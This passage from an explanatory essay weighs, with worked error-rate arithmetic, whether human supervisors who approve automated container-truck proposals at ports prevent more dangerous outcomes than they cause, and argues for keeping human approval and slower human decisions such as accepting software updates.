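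u × c > e

Suppose the supervisor refuses nine in ten unsafe proposals and creates a new danger once in 5,000 proposals. If ten proposals in 10,000 are unsafe, the supervisor reduces dangerous outcomes from ten in 10,000 to three. If better software reduces unsafe proposals to one in 10,000, the supervisor raises dangerous outcomes from one in 10,000 to about two. The supervisor prevents as many dangerous outcomes as it creates when about one proposal in 4,500 is unsafe.

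Before a supplier could use this result to argue for removing the supervisor's approval, it would have to show that its software is past that point. By the 3/n rule, this takes about 13,500 proposals without an unsafe one. With 34 trucks each making 1.5 requests an hour, a port would collect that many in about 11 days of continuous work. Reviewing them properly, at two minutes each, would take 450 hours. The reviewers can't rely on the supervisors' own answers, because a supervisor who approves requests out of habit will also approve the unsafe ones. The evidence would also stop being valid at the next update to the driving software. Until a port has done this work, it should keep the approval and try to reduce e, for instance by making the selected truck flash its lights.

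The two arguments are mostly about different decisions. People are poor at reacting within half a second and at judging the four-hundredth request of a shift, so more human control over those tasks is likely to add errors. They are much better at deciding whether to accept an update, open another row or restart a fleet after a crash, when they have days to think and can ask for more evidence. Auckland's management used this kind of control well in June 2021, when it stopped automated work over what it called "a very small possibility" of harm. A port can make such decisions more likely by assigning them to someone whose pay and targets don't depend on how many containers the trucks move.
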